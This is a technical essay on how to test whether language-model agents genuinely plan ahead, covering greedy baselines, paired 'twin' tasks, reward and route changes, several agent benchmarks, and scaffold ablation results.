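This matters for language models because researchers often test them on the easy domains. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without planning software, averaged about 97% on four sets of tasks from the benchmark PlanBench: depots, logistics, and disguised versions of logistics and the blocks world. The one-goal-at-a-time search had solved 99 of 100 problems on the ordinary versions of these three domains, though the individual problems were different. Disguising the names makes a memorized solution harder to recall, but it doesn't make the subgoals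 interfere more. The 97% score is therefore good evidence that the model can produce valid plans, but weak evidence that it looks far ahead.

Width is different from planning depth. Moving a block onto the table from underneath twenty others has width 1, but it takes 42 actions if picking up and putting down count separately, and each action is obvious.

### Why the score has to be named

Whole benchmarks, like the Sussman anomaly, can be greedily solvable under one score and not under another. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) examines 30 classical planning domains using the number of actions that would still be needed if actions never undid anything. In 13 of the domains, this score has no local minima, which are states where every way out first makes the score worse. In 12 domains, a hill-climbing search that is given the score provably finds a plan in polynomial time.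 But computing the score exactly is NP-hard, so a greedy policy that used it could be relying on a great deal of search to compute it.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) did something similar for 155 environments from common reinforcement-learning benchmarks, mostly Atari and other video games. It scored each action by the average total reward an agent would get by taking that action and then moving at random until the end. Always taking the highest-scoring action was optimal in about two-thirds of the environments. A follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023), added randomness to the environments and found that the same rule came within 5% of the optimal return in more than half of them.

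This surprising result should make evaluators suspicious of games as tests of planning. However, the score isn't local in the sense the audit requires, because estimating it means playing the game to the end many times. Laidlaw and colleagues make this explicit by defining an "effective horizon", which is roughly how many steps an agent must search exhaustively if it uses random play to evaluate the positions where the search ends.

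Taken to the limit, this gives an objection to the whole idea of greedy solvability. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward an agent gets by taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on. If the action brings an immediate reward *r* and leads to state *s*′, then

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + max over *a*′ of *Q*\*(*s*′, *a*′)

A policy that always takes the action with the highest *Q*\* is optimal by definition, even though it is greedy and simulates nothing. Every task can therefore be solved greedily under some score, so calling an agent "greedy" is informative only if we specify the score.

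Korf had noticed a version of this problem. "Get one move closer to the goal" gives a perfectly serializable series of subgoals for Rubik's Cube, but the only ways to check whether a given move achieves it are brute-force search and an exhaustive table. He tried four easily computed scores on the 2×2×2 cube, such as the number of pieces in the right place, and none had a positive correlation with closeness to the solution.

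The audit can still work despite this objection, but only with certain scores. The evaluator should choose scores that take little compute to derive from what the agent can see, and fix them before looking at the solutions. A trained model may have learned something close to *Q*\* for familiar tasks. Its good choices on those tasks would come from a cached policy, and any planning would have happened during training.

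### Traps for greedy policies

Wang and colleagues, who built the lookahead scaffold FLARE, have studied how greedy choice goes wrong. They consider environments where each action has a known result and a signal *r̂* evaluates each step. Their greedy policy is

π(*s*) = the action *a* that maximizes *r̂*(*s*, *a*, *T*(*s*, *a*))

where *T*(*s*, *a*) is the next state. For their proofs they use a more general score *û*(*s*, *a*), which can be any number attached to a state and an action.

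The paper first proves that a greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose action *a* scores higher than action *b*, but neither gives an immediate reward. Action *a* leads to a state with no later reward, while *b* leads to a state that gives a reward of *M* on the next step. The greedy policy takes *a* and gets zero, however large *M* is.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that any score that doesn't account for what the environment will do later fails in some environment. It starts with a score and then constructs an environment where that score fails. It does not show that the scores models actually use are bad in ordinary tasks, and it doesn't apply to *Q*\*, which would rank *b* first in this environment.

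The second proof concerns beam search, which keeps the best *B* partial plans at each step instead of only one. If the first step offers *B* + 1 decoy actions that score 1 and one good action that scores 0, the search drops the good action before any reward has appeared. With a beam of eight, nine decoys are enough.

According to the third proof, one step of lookahead solves the first environment, but Wang and colleagues count depth in two ways. In this proof, a lookahead of *k* = 1 adds the immediate reward and the reward from the next step. In their appendix, a lookahead of *k* adds up *k* rewards, so *k* = 1 covers only the immediate one. By that count, a one-step lookahead gives zero for both actions, so the policy falls back on the misleading score and fails. Solving the environment then takes *k* = 2, the depth they use in their experiments. Auditors should report how many rewards their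 lookahead policy adds up, including the immediate one.

Looking any fixed number of steps ahead can still fail. According to the appendix, a policy that looks *k* steps ahead on a task of *H* steps can miss up to (*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1) rewards of the maximum size, rounded down. For example, a policy that looks two steps ahead on a ten-step task can miss three of these rewards.

For the experiments, Wang and colleagues used questions that an agent answers by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by relations. Each question came with a piece of the graph that was guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. They kept the model and the agent framework fixed and changed only the rule for choosing moves. These are the average scores over four models and two frameworks:

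| Dataset | Greedy | Beam search | Two-step lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP (mostly one or two moves) | 78.2% | 81.8% | 84.7% | 89.9% |
| GrailQA | 76.5% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| CWQ (typically two to four moves) | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |

These results provide most of what an audit needs. Every question has a path to its answer, so the optimum is close to 100%, and the greedy policy falls short of it by about 22 points on WebQSP and 40 on CWQ. An agent that scored 75% on WebQSP would have shown no sign of planning. FLARE closes about half the gap on WebQSP and 30% of it on CWQ.

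Wang and colleagues also looked for "myopic traps" at the first step. A trap is an action that scores among the best locally but leads somewhere much worse than an alternative, because it makes the answer unreachable or the path to it much longer. They identified traps from the graph, without running any agent. The greedy policy chose a trap 55.6% of the time, beam search 71.9%, two-step lookahead 23.6% and FLARE 17.8%. After their first mistake, the greedy policy reached the answer 5.4% of the time and FLARE 29.7%.

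The trap rates probably come from a harder subset of the questions. On WebQSP, the greedy policy chose a trap 51.8% of the time and recovered from 6.1% of its first errors. If those figures covered the whole dataset, its accuracy could not exceed about 51%, but its actual accuracy averaged 78%. The traps are therefore good evidence of how greedy policies fail, but not of how often they fail on the full benchmark.

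The most useful experiment for an evaluator is to control the agent's first move. Wang and colleagues found that all policies performed equally well when forced to start with a correct action, and that all of them failed when forced to start with a trap. If this holds up, these questions require almost no planning after the first decision, and a greedy policy can handle the rest. However, the paper reports the result in a single sentence, without numbers. Universal failure also fits poorly with FLARE's 29.7% recovery rate, unless the forced traps were worse than the usual first mistake. The experiment is easy to repeat on other benchmarks and worth repeating with the numbers reported.

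### Whether written reasoning is greedy

These experiments can't establish Wang and colleagues' broader claim that step-by-step reasoning is itself greedy, because the "reasoning" policy in them was designed to be greedy.

One of Wang and colleagues' results counts against the claim. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting, which they classify as having partial lookahead, succeeded 77.4% of the time. With 200 tasks, the difference is less than one task.

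Better evidence for the claim comes from a board game. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board. They used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models into search trees, which record the moves a model considered, the replies it expected, and so on. The models wrote out some lookahead, but their deepest lines averaged only 1.8 moves, counting both players' moves, while earlier research put human players at between 4 and 6.

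Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each move from its tree. One formula carried values back from the deepest positions, as a proper search would, while a myopic formula scored only the position right after the model's own move. The myopic formula predicted better for every model tested. When only one formula was right, it was the myopic one on 1,236 turns and the deep one on 512.

They also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

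A model can write lookahead without using it, so a reasoning trace does not prove that the model planned. But this evidence comes from only one game, and the paragraphs about immediate consequences may contain conclusions that the model reached through deeper analysis. The myopic formula also includes threats by the opponent, so its greedy choices use a fairly well-informed score.

Results from classical planning suggest the opposite. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) tested models on 360 newly created tasks and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. Gemini did worse but remained competitive when the names in the tasks were replaced with meaningless ones. A model probably could not match dedicated search programs on such tasks by picking whatever looked best at each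 step, but ruling this out would require running a greedy baseline on the same tasks.

The evidence suggests that written reasoning is sometimes greedy and sometimes not, depending on the model and the task. The general claim that it is greedy is therefore false, but it is still sensible to suspect greedy reasoning by default in any particular agent.

### Trial and correction

An agent can also get past a decision that requires foresight by noticing a bad choice and trying again. Suppose only one of four first actions leads to the goal and the agent picks at random. It succeeds 25% of the time with one attempt and 90% of the time with eight, even if it doesn't remember which actions failed. If it does remember, it always succeeds within four attempts.

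Real agents rely heavily on correcting failures after they occur. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to do command-line tasks and sorted the successful runs. In the version that solved the most tasks, 82 of 111 successes were "reactive", meaning that the failure in question occurred and the agent then diagnosed and fixed it. In the other 29, the failure never occurred, but this doesn't prove foresight, since the model may simply have known the right command. This is a small model, and stronger ones may depend less on correction.

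Frequent feedback makes trial and correction easier. If a test fails one step after a wrong choice, the agent can try every option, but if the failure appears fifty steps later, it may run out of budget first. The scaffold can also make trial and correction easier. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) saves checkpoints of the agent's context and environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier state with information from the failed attempt. This raised success rates across several models and scaffolds. Checkpoints are useful for building an agent, but an evaluation that allows them is a poor test of whether the agent could have chosen correctly the first time.

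The audit should therefore include a policy that chooses at random, undoes its choice when it fails, and has the same number of attempts as the agent. The evaluator also needs to know which actions are reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, such as reading a file; those with an exact inverse; those that the agent can compensate for only with some extra effort or loss; and those it can't compensate for at all, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

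If the agent can fully undo the important decision in a task, the evaluator can run the task again with that decision made irreversible. The drop in success shows how much the agent relied on correcting it. Only that decision should be irreversible, because if every action were final, a typing error could end the run and the test would measure execution again.

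## Building tasks in which looking ahead changes the first action

If an audit shows that a greedy policy or a fixed workflow can solve a benchmark, the evaluator needs different tasks. Good ones follow five rules:

1. The locally attractive action is sometimes wrong. It must also sometimes be right, or an agent could succeed by always refusing the obvious option.
2. The fact that decides between the options lies several steps away.
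3. The agent can't undo its choice.
4. Surface cues, such as the wording or the order of the options, don't reveal the answer.
5. The rules of the environment are new enough that the agent can't recall the answer from training.

### A pair of twin tasks

Suppose an agent has a key that breaks after one use and fits two cupboards. The near cupboard contains 10 coins, and the far one contains only a red stone. Before acting, the agent reads the rules of the building:

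- The mill turns red stones into green powder and blue stones into yellow powder.
- The kiln turns green powder into white discs and yellow powder into black discs.
- A white disc opens the safe, which contains 100 coins.

The agent should open the far cupboard, because the red stone eventually becomes a white disc. In the twin task, the kiln turns green powder into black discs and yellow powder into white ones. The red stone now ends up as a useless black disc, and the building has no other stones, so the agent should take the 10 coins.

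A greedy policy that counts coins opens the near cupboard in both twin tasks, and a policy that always holds out for the larger reward opens the far one in both. Any fixed rule of this kind gets only one twin right, so the evaluator should give credit only for getting both right. An agent that ignores the kiln opens the far cupboard with the same probability *q* in each twin. Its chance of getting both right is therefore *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%, the rate for random choice.

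The twins contain the same words in a different order, which removes the simplest surface cues. But an agent that had seen many such pairs could still learn that one version of the kiln means "far". The evaluator should also vary the colour of the stone, the mill's recipes and the disc that opens the safe, so that no single line predicts the answer. Swapping the positions of the cupboards and replacing mills and kilns with invented machines also helps. An agent can still work backwards from the safe, which is also a form of planning.

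With only two options, the task tests whether the agent predicts consequences, not whether it can search through many alternatives. Adding more cupboards, each with its own chain, would test search as well.

Now suppose the agent must also carry its reward through 50 doors, typing a listed code at each, and one wrong code ends the run. At 99% accuracy per door, even a perfect planner finishes only about 60% of its runs. Another agent always opens the far cupboard but gets 99.9% of the codes right, so it finishes 95% of the runs in which the far cupboard is correct. If those runs make up 80% of the test, it succeeds 76% of the time and outranks the perfect planner. The evaluator should therefore score the first choice separately from the final result. Here the first choice is how the agent uses the key, since it may reasonably look around before then.

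A wrong first action doesn't always mean the model failed to look ahead. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) reports that 58.3% of the invalid plans it examined broke a rule of the domain at the first action, which suggests that models lose track of the current state. The first actions being compared should therefore both be legal, and the evaluator should count illegal actions separately from legal but short-sighted ones.

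### Varying depth and length independently

Adding machines makes this task deeper, and adding only doors makes it longer without changing the depth. To change only the depth, the evaluator can replace doors with machines so that the total number of actions stays the same, for example by comparing a version with 2 machines and 58 doors with one that has 8 machines and 52 doors. Opening either cupboard should lead to the same number of actions, so that an agent can't succeed by picking the shorter route.

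The doors should come after the safe. If they came between the machines, an agent that simulates every action would have to look further ahead to reach the decisive fact. Putting them before the choice would fill the context with old steps, which can cause errors unrelated to planning.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| First choices stay correct as machines are added, but fewer runs finish as doors are added | The agent plans, and slips in execution limit it |
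| Runs finish reliably, but the agent gets at most 25% of deep pairs right | The agent executes well but doesn't look that far ahead |
| First choices get gradually worse with each extra machine | The agent looks ahead but makes mistakes while tracing the chain |
| First choices get worse when only doors are added | The longer description is distracting the agent |
| First choices and completion both stay high | The agent plans and executes well at these settings |

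Whether accuracy declines gradually or suddenly as machines are added can help distinguish tracing errors from a limit on how far ahead the agent can look. Each machine has two recipes, so an agent that traces each machine with 95% accuracy is right after eight machines with probability (1 + 0.9⁸)/2, or 72%. (A second mistake can cancel the first.) It gets both twins right about 51% of the time, compared with 82% with two machines. An agent that can look only two machines ahead would score perfectly on the two-machine version and 25% or below on the eight-machine version.

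The evaluator should also ask the agent what each machine does on its own. If the agent can't say what the kiln does to green powder, its wrong choice is evidence of poor reading.

### Changed rewards and blocked routes

Psychologists had a similar problem with rats, because a rat that runs through a maze without errors may know the layout or may have learned a sequence of turns. In experiments that go back to Edward Tolman, rats explored a maze with no reward in it. When the experimenter later added a reward, they quickly found the shortest route to it. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) describes a 1946 experiment in which Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish blocked the path that rats had learned and opened several new ones. The rats took a shortcut to the goal, which seemed to contradict the theory that they had learned only a fixed series of responses.

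*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) explains why such changes expose habits. A "model-free" learner stores the long-run value of each place or action, based on past rewards. If something changes further along the route, the stored value is out of date until the learner has travelled the whole route again. A "model-based" learner stores what each action leads to and works out the values when it has to choose, so it can adapt immediately. The first choice after the change, before any retraining, is therefore the informative one.

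Changed rewards and changed routes are not equally strong tests. A learner can also store a predictive map, called a successor representation, of how often it expects to visit each later state. If *M*(*s*, *s*′) is the expected number of future visits to *s*′ starting from *s*, with later visits counting for less, and *R*(*s*′) is the reward there, then the value of *s* is

*V*(*s*) = Σ *M*(*s*, *s*′) *R*(*s*′), summed over all *s*′

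If an agent has learned such a map from many runs of the original key task and finds out that the safe now contains only 5 coins, it can put the new number into the formula and correctly switch to the near cupboard without tracing the chain. But if the kiln's recipes change, *M* still predicts that the far cupboard leads to the safe, and the agent wastes its key. Russek and colleagues show in simulations that the basic predictive map has this weakness. So an agent that adapts to changed rewards but not to changed routes may be relying on a stored map. Passing both tests is better evidence of planning, but it isn't conclusive, because an agent can also pass both with a map that it updates by replaying old experience.

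*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a way to run the two tests on people. Participants first see two three-image sequences that end in different rewards. They then see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final images swapped. Finally, they choose between the two starting images, which they haven't seen since the swap. To choose correctly, they must connect what they learned from the later part to the starting images.

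Telling a language model about a changed rule in a fresh prompt is a weaker test, because the model has had no chance to form a habit in that environment. An evaluator could let the agent complete the original key task twenty times, show it the changed kiln in isolation, and then give it the key again. Half of the changes should leave the correct choice the same, so that an agent can't pass by switching whenever something changes.

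### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) developed a test that measures habit and planning repeatedly in the same person. On each of 201 trials, 17 participants chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. The participant then chose again for a chance to win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so participants always had something to learn.

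The test depends on the rare transitions. Suppose symbol A usually leads to the green screen, but this time it leads to the pink one, and the participant wins a reward there. A habit learner becomes more likely to choose A again because that choice was rewarded, while a planner becomes more likely to choose B because B usually leads to the pink screen. People did some of both, with median weights of 61% on habit and 39% on planning in a model that combined the two strategies.

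Someone who gets a low planning score on this task may still be able to plan. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, the original version gave people little incentive to plan, and a later version rewarded planning more. For the same reason, the safe in the key task holds ten times as many coins as the near cupboard.

The two-step task has another problem when the participant is a language model. Centaur's developers trained the model on human choices in psychology experiments and used a reworded two-step task as a central test of whether it generalizes. It beat several baselines. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) disputes their interpretation, and scepticism seems right because the training experiments included the two-step task, and a model that imitates people can reproduce the signs of human planning without doing any planning.

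### CogEval and its successors

In 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues turned several of these experiments into text and gave them to eight language models (*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*). In one prompt, room 1 leads through room 3 to a chest with $10 in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to a chest with $50 in room 6. The model must choose the first room. Follow-up prompts put $100 in room 5, swap the doors of rooms 3 and 4, add a shortcut, or block the usual route.

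The results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It averaged 0.67 after changes in reward, 0.60 after changes in the connections and 0.55 on detours without teleportation. On one map with dense clusters of rooms, it never found the shortest path to a neighbouring cluster in 30 attempts at the least random setting, and it succeeded in at most 10% of attempts at the other settings. Models could often list the connections correctly but invented doors or went in loops when they had to use those connections to find a route.

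Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no general planning ability out of the box. They attributed the better scores on simple maps to prompts that laid out whole routes, which left a model only one step to change in a route it had already read. Evaluators can avoid this by listing the connections separately and in random order.

In the six-room examples, putting $100 in room 5 and swapping the doors both change the right answer from room 2 to room 1, so a model that switched its answer after every change would get both right. Likewise, a model that always chose the new door would be right in the printed examples of the non-teleporting shortcut and the detour to room 6. CogEval is a useful source of test designs, but each change needs a matching control in which the old choice remains correct.

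Some of the failures persisted in later models. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even GPT-5-Thinking got stuck in loops and made invalid moves on the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. Researchers have also continued to borrow from animal experiments. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (2024) includes a shortcut test in ten environments, and *CheeseBench* (2026) includes a text version of the T-maze, in which an animal must choose the arm with the reward. A T-maze whose reward stays in one place is a poor test of planning because an agent can pass by repeating the choice that worked last time.

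### HORIZON: longer tasks, but not necessarily deeper ones

Recent agent benchmarks are more realistic than these puzzles but follow the five rules less closely. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) introduced HORIZON, a benchmark that covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. (A different team built FLARE.) The paper defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the fewest actions an optimal policy needs, so an agent's wasted steps don't make a task count as longer. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of 8.

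HORIZON extends tasks in two ways. "Depth extension" inserts extra steps that the agent can't skip, such as permission checks. "Breadth extension" joins several independent tasks into one. Both increase the number of actions, but neither necessarily increases planning depth. An agent can deal with a permission check when it reaches it. An agent that completes single tasks 80% of the time will complete all of four independent tasks only 41% of the time, even if it plans just as well.

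Wang, Bai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in all four domains and found that success fell sharply once tasks were extended past a certain point. They also used a language model to label the causes of failure in more than 3,100 runs, and concluded that planning and memory errors are the dominant causes of failure in long tasks. The labels seem reasonably consistent. On 40 runs, agreement between the model and a human annotator was 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, though agreement between two human experts was only 0.61.

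However, the "planning error" category covers more than failures to look ahead. It includes an agent that deletes a backup before it has finished transferring the data, which shows a lack of foresight. It also includes an agent that looks for the most upvoted answer on a web page but forgets to change the sorting from "New" to "Top". That agent may have just skipped a step. HORIZON's results are good evidence that agents struggle with longer tasks, but they can't show how much of the decline comes from planning.

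### Impossible tasks and formal checks

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had much tighter control over what counts as a correct plan. They described 50 tasks in ordinary language and checked every action against a hidden formal model written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The tasks came from five domains, two of them new, and they replaced object names with random strings to make recall harder. When agents acted step by step, a single action that was impossible in the current state ended the run.

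The best configuration, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it had to submit a whole plan. The best agent that acted one step at a time used the same model and solved only 40%. Agents acting this way often had mistaken beliefs about the current state. They checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and impossible actions ended about two-thirds of their runs on solvable tasks. The environment can't explain the gap, because an agent could have requested the full description, written the whole plan and then carried it out.

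These results measure state tracking more than foresight. Only 2.5% to 9% of the submitted plans, depending on the prompting strategy, contained legal actions throughout but missed the goal. The benchmark also shows why plan length is a poor measure of planning depth. One task, carrying balls with two grippers, takes at least 29 actions that mostly repeat a simple pattern, while the blocks-world tasks take at most 14 but have subgoals that interfere with each other.

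Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, and these are the most useful for testing lookahead. The researchers made them by slightly changing solvable tasks, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city. They resemble the twin tasks because an agent that always tries to reach the goal can solve the original but always fails the altered version. An agent that calls every task impossible makes the opposite error, so an evaluator has to report both kinds of error.

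Systems recognized that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. They wrongly called a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. They seem strongly inclined to try whatever the user requests, so the low detection rate may reflect training as well as poor foresight. Of the 22 detections made before acting, 13 were on a single task in which neither gripper could ever pick up a ball. An agent can notice that before its first move, whereas a missing truck matters only near the end of the delivery. Future tests should vary how far ahead the obstacle lies.

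All four models tested were older ones not trained for long reasoning: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The figures therefore don't show what current models can do.

### YC-Bench: delayed consequences and learned rules

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) has models run a simulated startup for a year, starting with $200,000. The agent accepts contracts, assigns employees and pays salaries. About a third of the clients are traps. Their contracts pay well, but the workload at least triples after the agent accepts one, making the deadline almost impossible to meet. Repeated work for a good client builds trust, which cuts the workload of that client's contracts by up to half. A greedy baseline always takes the best-paid contract.

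YC-Bench therefore follows the first rule well, and many consequences arrive late. Only three of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, averaged more than $1 million at the end of the year across three runs each. Seven ended with less than their starting capital on average.

The agent can't foresee which clients are traps. It has to find out by failing, and then "avoid clients whose contracts have failed" is a good fixed rule. The system prompt includes a warning that some clients are unreliable, an instruction to check their history, and a five-step work loop. Gemini 3 Flash repeated almost the same cycle every turn and rarely inspected a contract, yet it averaged $394,000 and ranked fifth. This suggests that a fixed workflow can do quite well, though still far worse than the leaders.

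Memory and execution also affect the score. The agent sees only its last 20 turns, so it must save anything important in a notepad. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a sensible plan but failed to follow it. It wrote down a rule to do one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn.

The simulation could still support a good test of planning. An evaluator could save it just before the agent chooses between a well-paid contract and a worse-paid one that builds trust, then run two copies. One copy leaves enough of the year for the trust to make up for the lower pay, while the other ends too soon. An agent that looks ahead should choose differently in the two copies.

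### HeroBench: committing to a whole plan

*HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark closest to the twin design. It is based on a role-playing game in which the player gathers materials, makes equipment and fights monsters. The model reads the rules and must submit a complete program of actions, with no chance to correct it during the game. In the combat tasks, the model must work out which equipment will defeat a particular monster and then trace each item back through its ingredients. The hardest tasks take more than 900 actions on average.

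Some versions add equipment that looks useful but is impossible to make, because an ingredient or workshop is missing somewhere in the crafting chain. This is the same trap as the far cupboard in the second twin. Anokhin and colleagues tested five models on three versions of the hardest tasks. The "levelling" version also requires the player to build up crafting skills first.

| Model | Hardest base tasks | With levelling | With levelling and impossible items |
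|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Surprisingly, the impossible items made almost no difference to success, while levelling greatly reduced GPT-5's success. Each version had only about 20 tasks, so one task changes the score by about five points, and the test could have missed a modest effect. The models may have traced the chains correctly, or the false items may never have looked like good choices to them. A greedy baseline that picks the strongest-looking equipment would help to distinguish these explanations.

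HeroBench also separates mistakes in choosing equipment from mistakes in carrying out the plan, such as gathering too few materials. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 37.8% of the base tasks. Wrong equipment alone accounted for 22.2 percentage points of this, execution errors alone for 1.1, and both together for 7.8. This breakdown is more informative than the overall score, but choosing equipment also requires a lot of arithmetic about damage and resistance, so a wrong choice doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to look ahead. Depth and length also rise together, from about 6 subtasks and 40 actions at the easiest level to 39 subtasks and 663 actions at the ninth.

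Both problems have fairly simple fixes. The evaluator can state the outcome of every possible fight in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to calculate it. The evaluator can then make pairs of tasks that differ only in whether one distant ingredient exists, and score the choice of equipment separately from the rest of the program.

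## Measuring what the scaffold contributes

An agent might open the right cupboard in both twin tasks only because its scaffold prompted it to list the consequences of each option before acting. The system has then passed the test, but we have learned less about the model. To measure the scaffold's contribution, evaluators can replace the whole scaffold with another one, or run an ablation, which removes a single component and leaves everything else unchanged.

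Swapping scaffolds shows which of two systems works better, but not why. Claude Code and Codex, the coding scaffolds of Anthropic and OpenAI, differ from a simple loop in their prompts, editing tools, to-do lists and much else. If a scaffold's planning tool raises the score by eight points and its clumsy file editor lowers it by eight, a swap against a simple loop would show no difference, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the planning tool does nothing.

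If an ablation changes only one component, any difference in score must come from that component. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists what has to stay fixed, including the model, the prompt, the tasks, the token budget, the scaffold's version and the scoring. This is difficult with planning components because they usually make extra model calls, so an agent without its planner also uses fewer tokens. An evaluator can control for this by adding a third arm in which the agent has no planner but can use the saved tokens for something else.

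### Two swaps that seem to disagree

METR measures most of its time horizons (the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time) with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of acting and observing. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises on strategy before every action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate them. Critics suspect that specialized scaffolds would do much better. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, for example, credits Claude Code and Codex with much of the improvement in real-world coding during 2025.

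In February 2026, METR published a direct comparison of scaffolds, resampling its data many times and recalculating the time horizons each time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, barely changed its horizon, so a lack of tokens probably wasn't limiting it.

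This result is little evidence about planning. Triframe includes a planning step before every action, and the prompts of Claude Code and Codex include instructions to write to-do lists on long tasks, so both scaffolds in the GPT-5 comparison had planning aids. Only one scaffold in the Opus 4.5 comparison had them, but they may have helped about as much as they hurt. In one run, Opus 4.5 wrote a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

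Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant that require searching the web, reading files and combining information. Starace gave five models three attempts at each question in three scaffolds. The first was ReAct. In the second, a planner writes the next steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends it back for a new plan. In the third, a planner without tools writes one plan, and an executor that starts from a fresh prompt follows it. These are the scores on the harder questions, leaving out attempts that crashed because of a particular fault in Anthropic's web tool:

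| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

The largest gap, 28 points for Opus, could come from planning or from better tools. The ReAct agent worked through a web browser and had no text editor, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. Under either explanation, we would expect Opus to do about equally well in the two planning scaffolds and worse in ReAct. Testing a ReAct agent with the search tool and editor would distinguish between the explanations, and it would be cheap to run.

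The crashes also make the size of the gap uncertain. They occurred only when Anthropic's models ran in the two planning scaffolds, where Opus lost between a sixth and a fifth of its attempts at the harder questions. Counting those attempts as failures cuts its gap from 28 points to 14. The crashes happened after the software had cleared earlier web results from the context, so the lost attempts were probably longer and harder than average. Without the crashes, the gap would probably have been between 14 and 28 points.

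Only the two planning scaffolds had the same tools. The difference between them was 1.3 points for Opus, too small to distinguish from zero, but Haiku did 26.2 points worse with the single plan and Gemini 10.9 points better. So even with equal tools, what a planning scaffold adds depends on the model. Haiku may have needed the chance to revise a bad plan, though the rater or the fresh prompt could also explain its result.

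Tools and the reasoning setting are two likely reasons these results differ from METR's. Starace switched reasoning off for every model to control costs, so a separate planning step may have been the models' main chance to think before acting. A model that already reasons before each action has less use for such a step. Running the same experiment with reasoning on would test this explanation.

The tasks also differ. Failed tests let a coding agent correct many of its wrong choices, but an agent that follows a wrong lead in a web search may reach a plausible answer with no sign of the mistake.

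METR's test was also less sensitive. On the curve METR fitted for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Starace's 28-point gap would correspond to roughly a fourfold difference in time horizon, and a 14-point gap to a bit less than a twofold difference. This conversion is crude because the tasks are so different. But METR would probably have noticed a fourfold difference and could easily have missed a twofold one, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

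### What swaps can hide

Newer models' scores still depend heavily on the scaffold. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark in *Finding the Right Fit*. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in OpenHands but only 30% in PI, a lean scaffold with four tools. GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Changing the scaffold therefore reversed the order of the two models. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also reports that changing the scaffold can reverse a ranking.

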